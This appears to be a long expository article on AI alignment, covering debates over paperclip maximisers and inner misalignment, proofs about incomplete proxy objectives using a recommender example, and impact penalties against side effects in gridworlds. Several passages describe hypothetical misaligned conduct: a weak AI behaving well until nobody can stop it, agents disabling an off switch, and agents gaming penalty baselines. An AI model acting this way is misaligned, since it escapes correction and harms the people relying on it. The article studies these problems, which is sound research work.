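Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, replied that they had counted the wrong things. He would count the internal programs that produce each behaviour, giving simpler programs more weight. This weighting explains why networks work on new data, but it leaves open whether people would like the simplest goal that scores well in training.

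Thorstad illustrates the objection to counting options with a more everyday example. He could help an old lady across the street, or he could rob, blackmail or murder her. Most of these options are wicked, but adding more wicked options to the list doesn't make him more likely to choose one.

Thorstad also offers evidence, though it is thin. An agent trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys and ignore the chests, but it was a very simple system. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible, it replied that it would not give every living person tumours to speed up the trials. This shows that GPT-4o can give the right answer but, as with the burning building, it is much weaker evidence of how a more powerful system would act.

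In July 2024 Richard Ngo, a researcher formerly at OpenAI, posted *A simple case for extreme inner misalignment* on LessWrong, in which he tried to explain why training might produce a squiggle maximiser. He offered it as a reconstruction of Yudkowsky's thinking that he did not necessarily endorse. The argument is that as minds become more intelligent, they find shorter and more general ways to represent what they know. If they represent their goals in the same way, the goals should become simpler too. The simplest goals of wide scope are something like "as many copies as possible of this small pattern", which is the goal of a squiggle maximiser.

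Ngo's argument is doubtful where it moves from knowledge to goals. Newton compressed the motions of the planets into a few laws and kept his other interests. A shorter description of those motions is an improvement if it predicts them equally well, but shortening a goal may change it, and a machine intelligent enough to notice would have reason to keep the original. The argument fits better with systems that are not yet coherent enough to protect their goals.

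Yudkowsky thinks it makes no difference whether the machine wants one thing or many. In a social-media post, he objected to people who call the paperclip maximiser "monomaniacal", as Pinker had. He wrote that he had used one goal because it made the reasoning easier to explain. In his view, a superintelligence that wanted paperclips and staples, or a hundred different things, would lead to the same result, as long as none of those things was a galaxy full of people enjoying life and caring about one another. He added that human beings would seem just as narrow to a mind that cares only about arranging dust specks in prime-numbered heaps.

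He thought a hundred uncontrolled goals had practically no chance of including the right one, just as monkeys have practically no chance of typing Shakespeare in a hundred tries. He answered the objection that language models learn from human writing by saying that monkeys typing letters at the frequencies of real English would be vastly more likely to produce Shakespeare than ordinary monkeys, but still never would.

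This answers Pinker, since replacing paperclips with staples or clocks would not save anyone. But the comparison with monkeys depends on the disputed assumption that training gets no closer to human values than letter frequencies get to *Hamlet*. Language models grew out of programs that strung letters together by frequency, and they now write passable sonnets. That doesn't prove Yudkowsky wrong, because writing about kindness is much easier than being kind, but it does suggest that the comparison can't settle how likely training is to produce human values.

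### Weak machines and slow institutions

In the 2023 LessWrong post *Non-superintelligent paperclip maximizers are normal*, Jessica Taylor argued that a paperclip maximiser without superintelligence would behave normally. An example with invented numbers shows why this is plausible. Suppose a machine of ordinary ability could take a job and buy ten million paperclips with its wages. It could instead rob a bank and buy twenty million, but with a 90% chance of being caught and getting none. The robbery would yield two million paperclips on average, fewer than the job, so the machine would take the job. It would probably keep its contracts and pay its taxes for similar reasons.

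A machine with a strange goal is therefore dangerous only when it can achieve that goal better through crime than through work, which is probably when nobody can stop it. This means that years of good behaviour from a weak machine reveal very little about its goal.

In 2016, Caplan agreed with Yudkowsky that a paperclip maximiser would have reason to harm people, but he found it implausible that a machine could become that strong so suddenly. He said he would be grateful for self-driving cars within ten years, and driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers well before then. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that nobody could name a date for general AI, but he did say what would prove him wrong. He would be "pretty shocked" if an AI could pass a strict test of every human ability that an hour's conversation can reveal, and ordinary life was still going on two years later.

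Language models can now talk for an hour about almost anything, and ordinary life continues. A strict examiner could still catch them out, so Yudkowsky's condition may not have been fully met, but he had expected the world to end before AI got this far.

Yudkowsky is no less worried now. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan took a very different view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations can change. They take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence. They call societal resilience the most neglected defence against the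 risks of AI.

The writer Ramez Naam, whom Pinker quotes, had made a similar point about manufacturing. An AI that designs a faster chip still has to manufacture it, and chip factories need energy, sealed rooms and materials from all over the world. The delays this causes give people time to notice that something is wrong. They protect people less well if the AI can pay or persuade others to run the factory, or if its owners are happy to run it for profit.

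### Headlines and a clicking game

Bostrom's book was a *New York Times* bestseller, and Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half* (2017) credits it with bringing the word "superintelligence" into popular use. The paperclip example spread with it. *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* (Chen, 2014) describes a machine that collects paperclips, makes itself more intelligent to collect more, then buys them, steals them and perhaps turns the Earth into a factory. In Michael Shermer's column for Scientific American, the universe ends up as "paperclips and paperclip makers".

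Both retellings begin with an AI designed or programmed to get paperclips, which is the version Yudkowsky calls a distortion. Chen also reports that the danger comes from an agent that "lacks common sense". That phrase is misleading, because Bostrom had defined superintelligence as better than people at nearly everything, presumably including common sense. His machine instead lacks any concern for people. Readers who learned of the idea from newspapers therefore had good reason to ask, as Pinker and Mitchell did, how such an intelligent machine could act so foolishly.

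In October 2017 the game designer Frank Lantz released *Universal Paperclips*, a free browser game in which the player is the AI. It opens with a button that makes one paperclip per click. The player sells the paperclips, adjusts the price, and buys wire and machines that make paperclips automatically. By reaching production targets, the player earns the trust of the AI's human owners and spends it on processors and memory. Curing cancer and bringing about world peace also earn trust, but serve no other purpose in the game.

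Eventually the player has enough trust to release a fleet of hypnotic drones, and people disappear from the game. Later drones strip the Earth for wire. The player then launches probes that copy themselves across space, and has to fight the copies that drift away from the goal. The game ends when the player has turned all the matter in the universe into about 3 × 10⁵⁵ paperclips.

Universal Paperclips is an excellent lesson in instrumental convergence. Players soon want computing power and human trust, even without being told to seek them, because both help them make paperclips faster. Players also face the control problem that Gans described when their probes drift from the goal of making paperclips.

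Lantz leaves out how the machine got its goal. The player accepts it on the first click, so the game leaves open whether anyone would build such a machine or whether training would produce one. The owners never become suspicious or try to turn the machine off, and there is no rival AI until the player creates one by accident. Several billion people die off-screen. Most players know what the drones are for and release them anyway to see what happens next.

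### The premises still in dispute

Few of these critics deny that a mind could be both brilliant and indifferent to people. Müller and Cannon come closest to denying it, but their argument weakens if the machine has a fixed goal by which it judges all others. Few people would dispute, either, that a machine with no concern for people could harm them without malice if it already had the power to do as it liked.

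The assumption that an AI would be a maximiser is much more doubtful. Nobody has shown that training tends to produce a goal without limits or competing values, and nobody can show it by counting possible goals. Whether an AI could gain a decisive advantage depends on how fast AI improves and how much it can do without human help, and well-informed people still disagree widely about both. Instrumental convergence is a safe prediction for a maximiser within reach of absolute power, but a poor one for a weak machine or one that has several goals, including human welfare.

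## A recommender with four values: when an incomplete objective must do harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell set aside the disputed question of whether anyone will ever build a maximiser. In a paper presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2020, they suppose that someone has built one and left something out of its objective, and they work out when that person must end up worse off. The meta-reviewer recommended the paper partly for "formalizing accepted lore". In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth quotes Stuart Russell's informal version of that lore, which is that a system whose objective covers only some of the variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems give exact conditions in place of Russell's "often".

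### Attributes, costs and floors

In the model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world. A state of the world is a list of numbers, $s=(s_1,\dots,s_L)$, one for each attribute. The person's utility *U*(*s*) rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same. The person can change the world only through a robot.

A cost function *C*, which rises with every attribute, limits the robot to states where *C*(*s*) ≤ 0. Once the robot reaches that limit, it can get more of one attribute only by giving up some of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value, $b_i$.

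The person gives the robot a proxy that rises with *J* of the attributes and ignores the rest, where *J* is smaller than *L*. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell don't specify how the robot works. The robot can take any route through possible states, as long as the proxy eventually approaches its highest possible value. In the hotel, clean baths are an omitted attribute, and their lowest possible level is no scrubbing at all.

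### The recommender

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that ranks posts or videos for users. Its designers care about advertising revenue *r*, the quality of engagement *q* (whether people's interactions mean anything to them), the diversity of the content *d* and the well-being of the community *w*. Utility is the plain sum, and the limit stands for users' finite attention and the finite space on their screens:

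$$U=r+q+d+w,\qquad r^2+q^2+d^2+w^2\le 100$$

Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the designers tell the system to maximise *r* + *q*. The system starts from a chronological or random ranking, with plenty of diversity and well-being. Suppose the starting state is (1, 1, 7, 7), and the system raises revenue and quality in step while diversity and well-being fall in step.

| Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Utility |
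|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At the start, gaining a unit of revenue means losing about a seventh of a unit of diversity, so the trade raises utility. At (5, 5, 5, 5) the exchange is one for one, and this is the best state the system can reach. By (7, 7, 1, 1), gaining a unit of revenue means losing seven units of diversity, and the whole earlier gain in utility has been lost. Raising the proxy by the last 0.14 lowers utility by 1.86.

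Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that the system eventually does harm whichever two attributes the designers count. With the numbers above, utility ends at 14.1 for every pair, down from 16 at the start. But if the proxy adds up any three of the four attributes, those three end at 5.77 each and utility rises to 17.3. So in this example an incomplete objective can do more good than harm, even when the system optimises it fully.

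The loss stays small because the attention limit uses squares. Cutting diversity from 7 to 0 frees 49 of the 100 units of attention, but cutting it below 0 would use up attention again, because the square of a negative number is positive. In the general model, lowering an attribute always frees something, so the example fits that model only if the floors are at zero.

### What the theorems prove

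Theorem 1 concerns the attributes that the proxy ignores. If the robot's path settles at a final state *s*\*, then

$$s^*_k=b_k\quad\text{for every omitted attribute }k$$

In the final state, the proxy is as high as it can go, so well-being must be at its floor. If well-being were any higher, the robot could lower it slightly, which would leave the proxy unchanged and free some of the scarce resource. Spending that resource on revenue would then raise the proxy, which is impossible because the proxy is already at its maximum.

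This isn't yet a proof of harm. The three-attribute proxy drives the fourth attribute to its floor and still leaves the designers better off. Theorem 2 gives the condition under which the harm can be as large as anyone cares to name. For some level of utility *u*, take all the states that the robot can afford and that are worth at least *u* to the person, ignoring the floors:

$$\{s: C(s)\le 0\ \text{ and }\ U(s)\ge u\}$$

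The condition is that this set is compact for every *u*. Compact here means closed and bounded, so every state far enough away in any direction is either infeasible or has utility below *u*. If the condition holds, then for any *u*, however low, any proxy of the kind described and any attribute *k* that it omits, there is some *B* such that if the floor $b_k$ is below *B*, maximising the proxy brings utility down to *u* or lower. Conversely, if the condition fails, there is an incomplete proxy, and a route to its maximum, along which utility keeps returning to a tolerable level.

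To see why the condition is enough, call a state tolerable if it is worth at least *u*. Because the tolerable states form a compact set, one of them has the highest proxy score. From that state the robot can lower the omitted attribute further and use the freed resources to raise the proxy. The highest scores therefore belong to intolerable states, and a robot that keeps raising the proxy will end up in one, whatever method it uses.

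One referee of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper restated each result in a sentence of ordinary prose and complained that the assumptions about things strictly increasing were "doing a lot of work". The results do depend heavily on those assumptions, but this also makes the model useful, because anyone who doubts the conclusion can see which assumption to challenge. Another referee objected, less convincingly in hindsight, that the model assumed an AI able to do almost anything, when engineers would be building AI for narrow tasks for the foreseeable future.

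### A loss without limit

Two attributes are enough to show an unlimited loss. Let utility be *x* + *y*, let the proxy be *x* alone, and let the limit be

$$x+e^x+y+e^y\le 2$$

| *x* (the proxy) | *y* | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1.3 | −1.7 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1.9 | −0.9 |
| 3 | −21.1 | −18.1 |
| 5 | −151.4 | −146.4 |

A robot that starts at *x* = −3 does some good until it reaches (0, 0), the best possible state. Beyond that, increasing *x* requires exponentially larger reductions in *y*. Along the limit, utility equals 2 − *e*ˣ − *e*ʸ. Once *y* is well below zero, the last term hardly matters, and each further unit of *x* multiplies the loss by nearly three.

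Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain this with a quantity they call sensitivity, which is the utility gained per unit of resource spent on an attribute:

$$\text{sensitivity of }i=\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}$$

In this example the sensitivity of *x* is 1/(1 + *e*ˣ). At *x* = 5, a unit of resource adds only 1/149 of a unit of utility if the robot uses it for *x*, but almost a whole unit if the robot leaves it with *y*. The robot still uses the resource for *x*, because the proxy gives *y* no weight. The paper also proves that diminishing returns of this sort are sufficient for Theorem 2. The result requires utility and cost each to be a sum of separate terms, one per attribute. Each attribute's sensitivity must never rise as the attribute grows, and must shrink towards zero. The marginal cost of each attribute must also stay above some fixed positive amount.

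Everything in the table depends on *y* being able to fall to −151. If *y* could not fall below −2, the robot would have to stop at about *x* = 1, with utility near −1.

### How far down things can go

Neth's critique centres on floors, the lower limits on how far attributes can fall. Theorem 2 describes what happens if some omitted attribute can fall far enough, but it doesn't show that any real attribute can. In Neth's own example, a world starts with 2 units of each of two goods, worth 4 in total. Maximising one good ends with about 4.25 units of it and none of the other, which is a slight improvement. Neth writes that "The lower bound rescues us", because the second good can't fall below zero.

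He also finds the compactness condition too strict, because no utility function with a worst possible value can satisfy it. The two-attribute example shows that whether a loss counts as unlimited depends on the scale chosen for utility. If we rescale its utility with an S-shaped curve, every state keeps its rank but all the values lie between 0 and 1. The best state is now worth 0.5 and the state at *x* = 5 is worth practically 0. The robot still takes the same path to the same very bad state, but the loss is no longer unlimited and Theorem 2 no longer applies.

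Neth's replacement, which he calls Actual Balance, requires only a ranking of states from better to worse. It holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. Theorem 1 then guarantees that maximising the proxy ends in a worse state than today's. This condition seems to fit ordinary cases much better. For example, a university department that counts publications will be worse off if its papers end up having no significance, however many there are, and we can see this without imagining infinitely bad papers.

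The recommender shows that Actual Balance is slightly stronger than necessary. Starting from (1, 1, 7, 7), the designers end up worse off even though the condition fails, because a state with no diversity and 5.77 of everything else would be worth 17.3, more than today's 16. Under Theorem 1, *all* the omitted attributes fall to their floors, so harm is guaranteed if every state with all of them at the floor is worse than today's. With diversity and well-being both at zero, utility can't exceed 14.1.

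For some goods, a floor of zero is also low enough to do great harm. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts Theorem 1 into a standard model of economic growth ("p(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe). In the model, a powerful AI maximises one part of human consumption and gives no weight to the rest. The neglected part uses resources, so the AI cuts it to its minimum, typically zero. If that part is oxygen, fresh water or a survivable temperature, people die out before it reaches the minimum.

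### Goods that rise together

Another assumption is that the robot can trade each attribute against the others. Economists had already studied this trade-off in people. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies a 1991 proof by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom that workers with several tasks shift their effort from those that are hard to measure to those that are easy to measure, as the hotel's cleaner does. The paper argues that the problem gets worse as AI agents acquire more tools, because the number of things that can go well or badly grows with the number of combinations of tools, while testing effort grows at most in proportion to the number of tools. Ten tools make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. But the paper assumes this growth rather than proving it, and many pairs of tools may not interact.

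Tasks don't always compete. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) uses the economists' distinction between substitutes, where work on one task makes further work on another harder, and complements, where work on one makes further work on the other easier. In the hotel, scrubbing baths and finishing rooms are substitutes, while making the bed and airing the room are complements. A good that uses none of the scarce resource is also safe. For example, describing photographs for blind users would be safe if it took no attention from anyone else.

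Complements can reduce the harm. Suppose that in the recommender, well-being always equals the quality of engagement. Maximising *r* + *q* then leads to (8.16, 4.08, 0, 4.08), worth 16.3 instead of 14.1. Diversity has no such complement and still falls to zero.

How long such a tie lasts may depend on how capable the system is. *The Economics of p(doom)* includes a case in which separating the two parts of consumption requires a technology that nobody has yet. The AI supplies both parts until it discovers the technology, then stops supplying the one its objective leaves out. Similarly, a weak recommender may be able to hold people's attention only by showing them things they are glad to have seen, while a stronger one might find other ways.

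### Stopping early

Both theorems describe where optimisation ends, but not how long it takes to get there. Neth points out that predicting how soon things go wrong would require further assumptions about the path optimisation takes. The recommender's designers, for instance, are better off than at the start for most of that path.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove something similar in a different way. They start with an agent that knows nothing about its surroundings or what its designer wants, and so does neither much good nor much harm. Then they let it pursue a proxy, with a penalty for straying from that ignorant behaviour. Their result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, is that however little information the designer can convey, some proxy pursued with some amount of pressure does better than ignorance, provided that the ignorant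 options are not all equally good.

With the penalty removed, Marklund and colleagues' main theorem sets a minimum on the information a safe proxy must contain. This minimum is the product of two factors, one of which grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The other grows as any particular outcome becomes harder to bring about, because the designer has to supply alternatives in case the preferred outcome can't be achieved. For a coding agent, they suppose that describing one outcome takes terabytes and that the designer needs to describe millions or billions of outcomes, which nobody could do.

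The amount is very sensitive to the first factor, which depends on how many bits it takes to pick out *some* safe outcome. If one outcome in a thousand were safe, ten bits would be enough. With a safety threshold of 0.5, a baseline of 0.001 and a one-in-a-million chance of reaching any given outcome, their formula gives a minimum of about four million bits, or half a megabyte. The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the others. They relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes together, but people and language models generalise far more widely than that.

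### Counting everything with the wrong weights

An objective can include everything people care about and still lead to a terrible outcome. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, examine proxies that rise with every attribute people care about but trade the attributes off at the wrong rates. They consider states in which no attribute can improve unless another gets worse. If people find one of these states terrible, there is a proxy of this kind that leads to it. In their example, a restaurant's AI manager values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but might still serve a great many meals that nobody enjoys.

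The recommender can go wrong in the same way if the designers count all four attributes but give revenue ten times the weight of each of the others. The system then ends near (9.9, 1, 1, 1), which is worth 12.8, less than the 14.1 they got by leaving out diversity and well-being altogether.

Cross and colleagues prove only that such proxies exist and don't address how likely training is to produce one. In another of their models, the proxy agrees closely with human values almost everywhere, and they make it catastrophic by adding a thin spike at the worst possible state. They describe that construction as not particularly natural. *Extinction Risks from AI* raises a more general doubt about toy models. It takes no side on the claim that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would end in human extinction, but sets out what a model would need to contain to test the arguments. The dynamics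 that matter may be beyond current scientific methods.

### Holding still, or checking often

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that some restraints work. If the robot must keep every omitted attribute at its starting value, and the proxy is the person's utility with those attributes fixed at those values, then every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility (Proposition 2).

How much this helps depends on how much slack there is. From (1, 1, 7, 7), diversity and well-being take up 98 of the 100 units of attention, and revenue and quality are already as high as the remaining two allow, so utility stays at 16. From (1, 1, 5, 5), some attention is unused, and the same rule raises utility from 12 to 20. The cleaner who went from 12 rooms to 15 by cutting idle time was also using slack.

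A robot would also have to recognise attributes that nobody had told it about, so practical versions penalise changes to the surroundings in general. But the world also changes by itself. One referee of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper imagined a growing tree whose height was not part of the proxy. A robot that had to hold the height constant would keep cutting the tree.

The other restraint is to revise the proxy as things change. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because the robot might destroy diversity instantly for a tiny gain in revenue, and the only safe instruction is to switch it off at once (Proposition 3). The next results therefore assume an efficient robot, one that reduces omitted attributes only as much as it must to increase the counted ones. If the proxy covers the *J* attributes with the highest sensitivities, every small increase in the proxy also makes the person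 better off (Theorem 3). The person can keep updating the proxy in this way, provided that the robot moves slowly enough to stay within the safe region between checks (Proposition 4).

In the recommender, an attribute's sensitivity is 1 divided by twice its value. At the start this is 0.5 for revenue and quality and 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designers' simple proxy was the right one. It stays right until (5, 5, 5, 5), where all four sensitivities are equal. The designers should stop optimising it there, because beyond that point diversity and well-being matter more.

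Whether the designers notice the change depends on how fast it happens. Suppose the system gets from (1, 1, 7, 7) to (7, 7, 1, 1) between two annual reviews. Designers who could measure utility perfectly would find a utility of 16 both times and conclude that nothing had happened. Wiener had the same worry about machines that act faster than people can correct them.

Combining both restraints leads to the best state (Proposition 5). The proxy covers only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds the rest fixed. Trading revenue against diversity gives (5, 1, 5, 7), worth 18, and trading quality against well-being then gives (5, 5, 5, 5), worth 20.

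But the second trade adds well-being to the proxy, and the designers had left it out because they couldn't measure it. Neth objects that someone who can measure every attribute and its sensitivity hardly needs a proxy. The referee with the tree made the same point about knowing *U* and *C*.

Neth prefers a less demanding rule, which is to stop when things seem to be getting worse and try to think of a better proxy. This requires people to know only whether utility is rising or falling, though even that can be hard. Something else may be causing the decline, or the damage may take years to show. If the harm to well-being appears two years late, the designers will see revenue and quality rising and everything else apparently steady, so they will have no reason to stop at (5, 5, 5, 5). The machine must also let people switch it off, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell have to assume too.

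## The robot and the vase: penalties for side effects

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that a robot can safely pursue an incomplete objective if it leaves everything the objective omits unchanged, but it must then know what its designers left out. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) had already illustrated the difficulty with a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. The robot knocks over a vase of water in its path because going round would take longer and its reward doesn't depend on the vase.

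Amodei and his co-authors, most of them at Google Brain or OpenAI, wanted to discuss accidents that researchers could study in ordinary machine-learning systems. They thought extreme scenarios about superintelligence could lead to needless speculation. Over the next few years, other researchers tried to build agents that would avoid breaking the vase without being told about it.

### Why nobody can list every vase

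If the designer subtracted points for breaking the vase, the robot could still short out a socket or damage the walls. Adding a penalty for each of these would cover only the accidents someone had thought of. The son's wish in the burning-building example grew in the same way, with a new clause for each outcome he disliked.

Amodei and colleagues suggested a link between side effects and the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. Early AI programs reasoned from written statements about the world. A programmer who stated that pushing a box changes its position also had to state that pushing it doesn't change the colour of the walls or empty the vase. With 20 actions and 100 facts, that could mean nearly 2,000 statements, almost all of them about facts that an action doesn't change. A designer who wants to prevent side effects needs a similar list of everything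 the robot should leave alone.

There were two reasons to hope for a general solution. Different tasks have similar side effects, since a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. And people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so an accidental change is more likely to be bad than good. A designer might therefore penalise any change the robot makes to its surroundings.

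### A baseline and a measure of deviation

An impact penalty is a deduction from the agent's reward that grows with how much the agent changes its surroundings. The agent receives

$$r-\beta\, d(s,s')$$

where *r* is the reward for the task, *s* is the state of the world after the agent acts, *s′* is a state to compare it with, and β is the weight of the penalty. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, separated two choices in this formula. One is the baseline *s′*, and the other is the deviation measure *d*, which says how far apart the two states are.

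A penalty is more flexible than a ban. A ban on irreversible actions would stop the robot from making an omelette, because that requires breaking eggs. With a suitably weighted penalty, the reward for the omelette is large enough to justify breaking the eggs, but the small gain from a shorter route isn't enough to justify breaking the vase.

A simple deviation measure asks whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. But an agent that has broken one vase can't get back, so it already pays the full penalty and has no reason to spare a second. Krakovna and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, proposed relative reachability instead. It measures how much harder the agent has made it to reach each possible state *x*, and averages over all of them:

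$$d(s,s')=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\max\bigl(R(s',x)-R(s,x),\,0\bigr)$$

In the simplest version, *R* is 1 if the agent can reach *x* and 0 if it can't. Suppose a room with two vases has 100 possible states, 25 for each combination of broken and intact vases. Breaking one vase puts 50 states out of reach, so the deviation is 0.5. Breaking both puts 75 out of reach and raises the deviation to 0.75, so the agent still has a reason to spare the second vase after breaking the first.

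Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, used goals in place of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its task. Before each action *a*, the agent estimates how well it could still do on each auxiliary goal *i* if it took the action, written *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*), and how well it could do if it did nothing (∅). It then maximises

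$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

The denominator keeps the penalty on a sensible scale. A simple example can use the number of auxiliary goals instead, which makes the fraction the average change. Suppose the route through the vase earns 10 and the detour earns 9. Breaking the vase changes the values attainable for those goals by 4 on average, and the detour doesn't change them.

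| Penalty weight λ | Route through the vase | Detour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.6 | 9 | The vase breaks |
| 0.25 | 9 | 9 | A tie |
| 0.5 | 8 | 9 | The vase survives |

The vase survives, even though the designer never mentions it, because breaking it would affect the agent's ability to do other things it might have been asked to do, such as putting flowers in it. Turner and colleagues chose the auxiliary goals at random and found that five were enough to prevent side effects in one of their tests. That is encouraging, but their simulated worlds had only a few objects, and a random goal is much more likely to involve a vase there than in a real house.

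The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. This matters when the agent expects someone to switch it off. Disabling the off switch would let it pursue every auxiliary goal for longer, so a penalty on losses alone would not deter it.

### Baselines that create bad incentives

Researchers tested these designs in gridworlds, simulated rooms where an agent moves one square at a time. In a test from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where the agent can't get it out, while a slightly longer one leaves it where the agent can move it back. Relative reachability and attainable utility both led the agent to take the longer route. The simpler measure failed with every baseline, because both routes make the exact starting position unreachable.

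The obvious baseline for measuring side effects is the state of the world when the agent starts. In one test, a conveyor belt in a sushi restaurant carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Eating the dish would change the starting state, so an agent penalised for any departure from that state takes the dish off the belt before the customer can eat it.

This problem goes away if the penalty compares the world with how it would have been had the agent never acted, since the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. But that comparison creates a different problem when the task is to prevent something. In another test, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to avoid the penalty.

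Turner and colleagues therefore compared each action with doing nothing for that one step. The agent receives one penalty for moving the vase and gains nothing by putting it back. The agent also has to simulate what happens next to catch delayed damage, such as a vase that breaks several steps after the agent puts it on a conveyor belt.

They compared these designs in five gridworlds:

| What the agent should avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | Attainable utility, step-by-step baseline | Attainable utility, starting-state baseline | Attainable utility, never-acted baseline |
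|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Bumping into a person | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Disabling its off switch | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Putting a rescued vase back on the belt | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |

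Only the step-by-step version passed every test, and it planned with a perfect model of its world. A version that learned by trial and error, without such a model, failed the off-switch test. The choice of baseline seems to have mattered more than using goals instead of states. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests too if it used their baseline and penalised gains as well as losses. The designers built these tests to expose known faults, so a perfect score is little evidence that a method avoids faults nobody had thought of.

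### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, soon found a fault in the step-by-step baseline. In their example, an agent has to open the front door of a house to go shopping, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent incurs the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, because doing nothing afterwards would leave the door open. Once the agent is outside, the baseline already includes the broken vase, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door.

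They proposed rewarding the agent for leaving the world in a state where it could still do other tasks. After finishing its job, the agent imagines being given a random new one, such as arranging the room in a particular way, and earns more the faster it could complete it. An agent that has broken the vase can never complete any task that needs the vase intact.

This reward alone would make the agent take the sushi, because a future task might involve sushi. So the agent earns the reward for a future task only if both it and an imaginary second agent that has done nothing so far could complete the task. If the customer eats the sushi when the agent does nothing, the second agent can't complete any task that needs it, and the real agent gains nothing by taking it.

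With this correction, the agent avoided every side effect in the gridworlds small enough for exact calculation. In a puzzle with two boxes and two coins, it trapped no boxes, while an agent rewarded only for reversibility trapped both. Collecting a coin was irreversible, so that agent had already lost its reward for reversibility and had no reason to avoid trapping the boxes. In a larger puzzle with three boxes, where a neural network had to estimate the rewards, the agent caused about one side effect per attempt, compared with three without the extra reward.

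In a world without chance events, the future-task approach gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability with a baseline in which the agent never acted. The main advance was a justification for the penalty. Side effects matter because people will want to use the same room again.

### SafeLife

In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) built a harder test from John Conway's Game of Life. Each cell of the game's grid is alive or dead, and its next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are alive, so a small disturbance can spread across the board. The SafeLife agent scores points for building patterns in marked places or removing unwanted red ones. Fragile green patterns surround the areas where it works, and it loses no points for disturbing them. Some levels also contain "spawners", which keep producing new yellow patterns at random.

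The test measures side effects by comparing the board after the agent has finished with how it would have looked without the agent. Wainwright and Eckersley trained some agents with no penalty, and others with a simple penalty for each cell that differed from its starting state. These are some of their average scores, each as a fraction of the maximum possible:

| Task | Penalty weight | Task completed | Damage to green patterns |
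|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns on a still board | 0 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| | 1 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| | 2 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Remove patterns from a still board | 0 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| | 1 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| | 2 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| Remove patterns near spawners | 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 |
| | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| | 1 | 0.29 | 0.10 |

On still boards, a moderate penalty cut the damage by about a third and reduced performance only slightly. Near spawners, it made the agent attack the yellow patterns to return the board to its starting state, which is the sushi problem on a larger scale. Damage to the patterns rose from 0.09 to 0.91 at a penalty weight of 0.5.

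When the only task was to walk to an exit, the unpenalised agent got there 64% of the time. A penalty weight of 0.1 cut this to 6.7% without protecting the green patterns. These results are evidence against a starting-state baseline more than against impact penalties in general. Relative reachability and attainable utility were not yet practical for worlds this large, though later work extended attainable utility to more complex worlds.

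### What a penalty can't tell apart

In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) identified problems that a better simulation wouldn't remove. Doing nothing is a safe baseline for a cleaning robot, but a car that does nothing on a motorway will crash. If that crash is the baseline, the car isn't penalised for harm that the crash would have caused.

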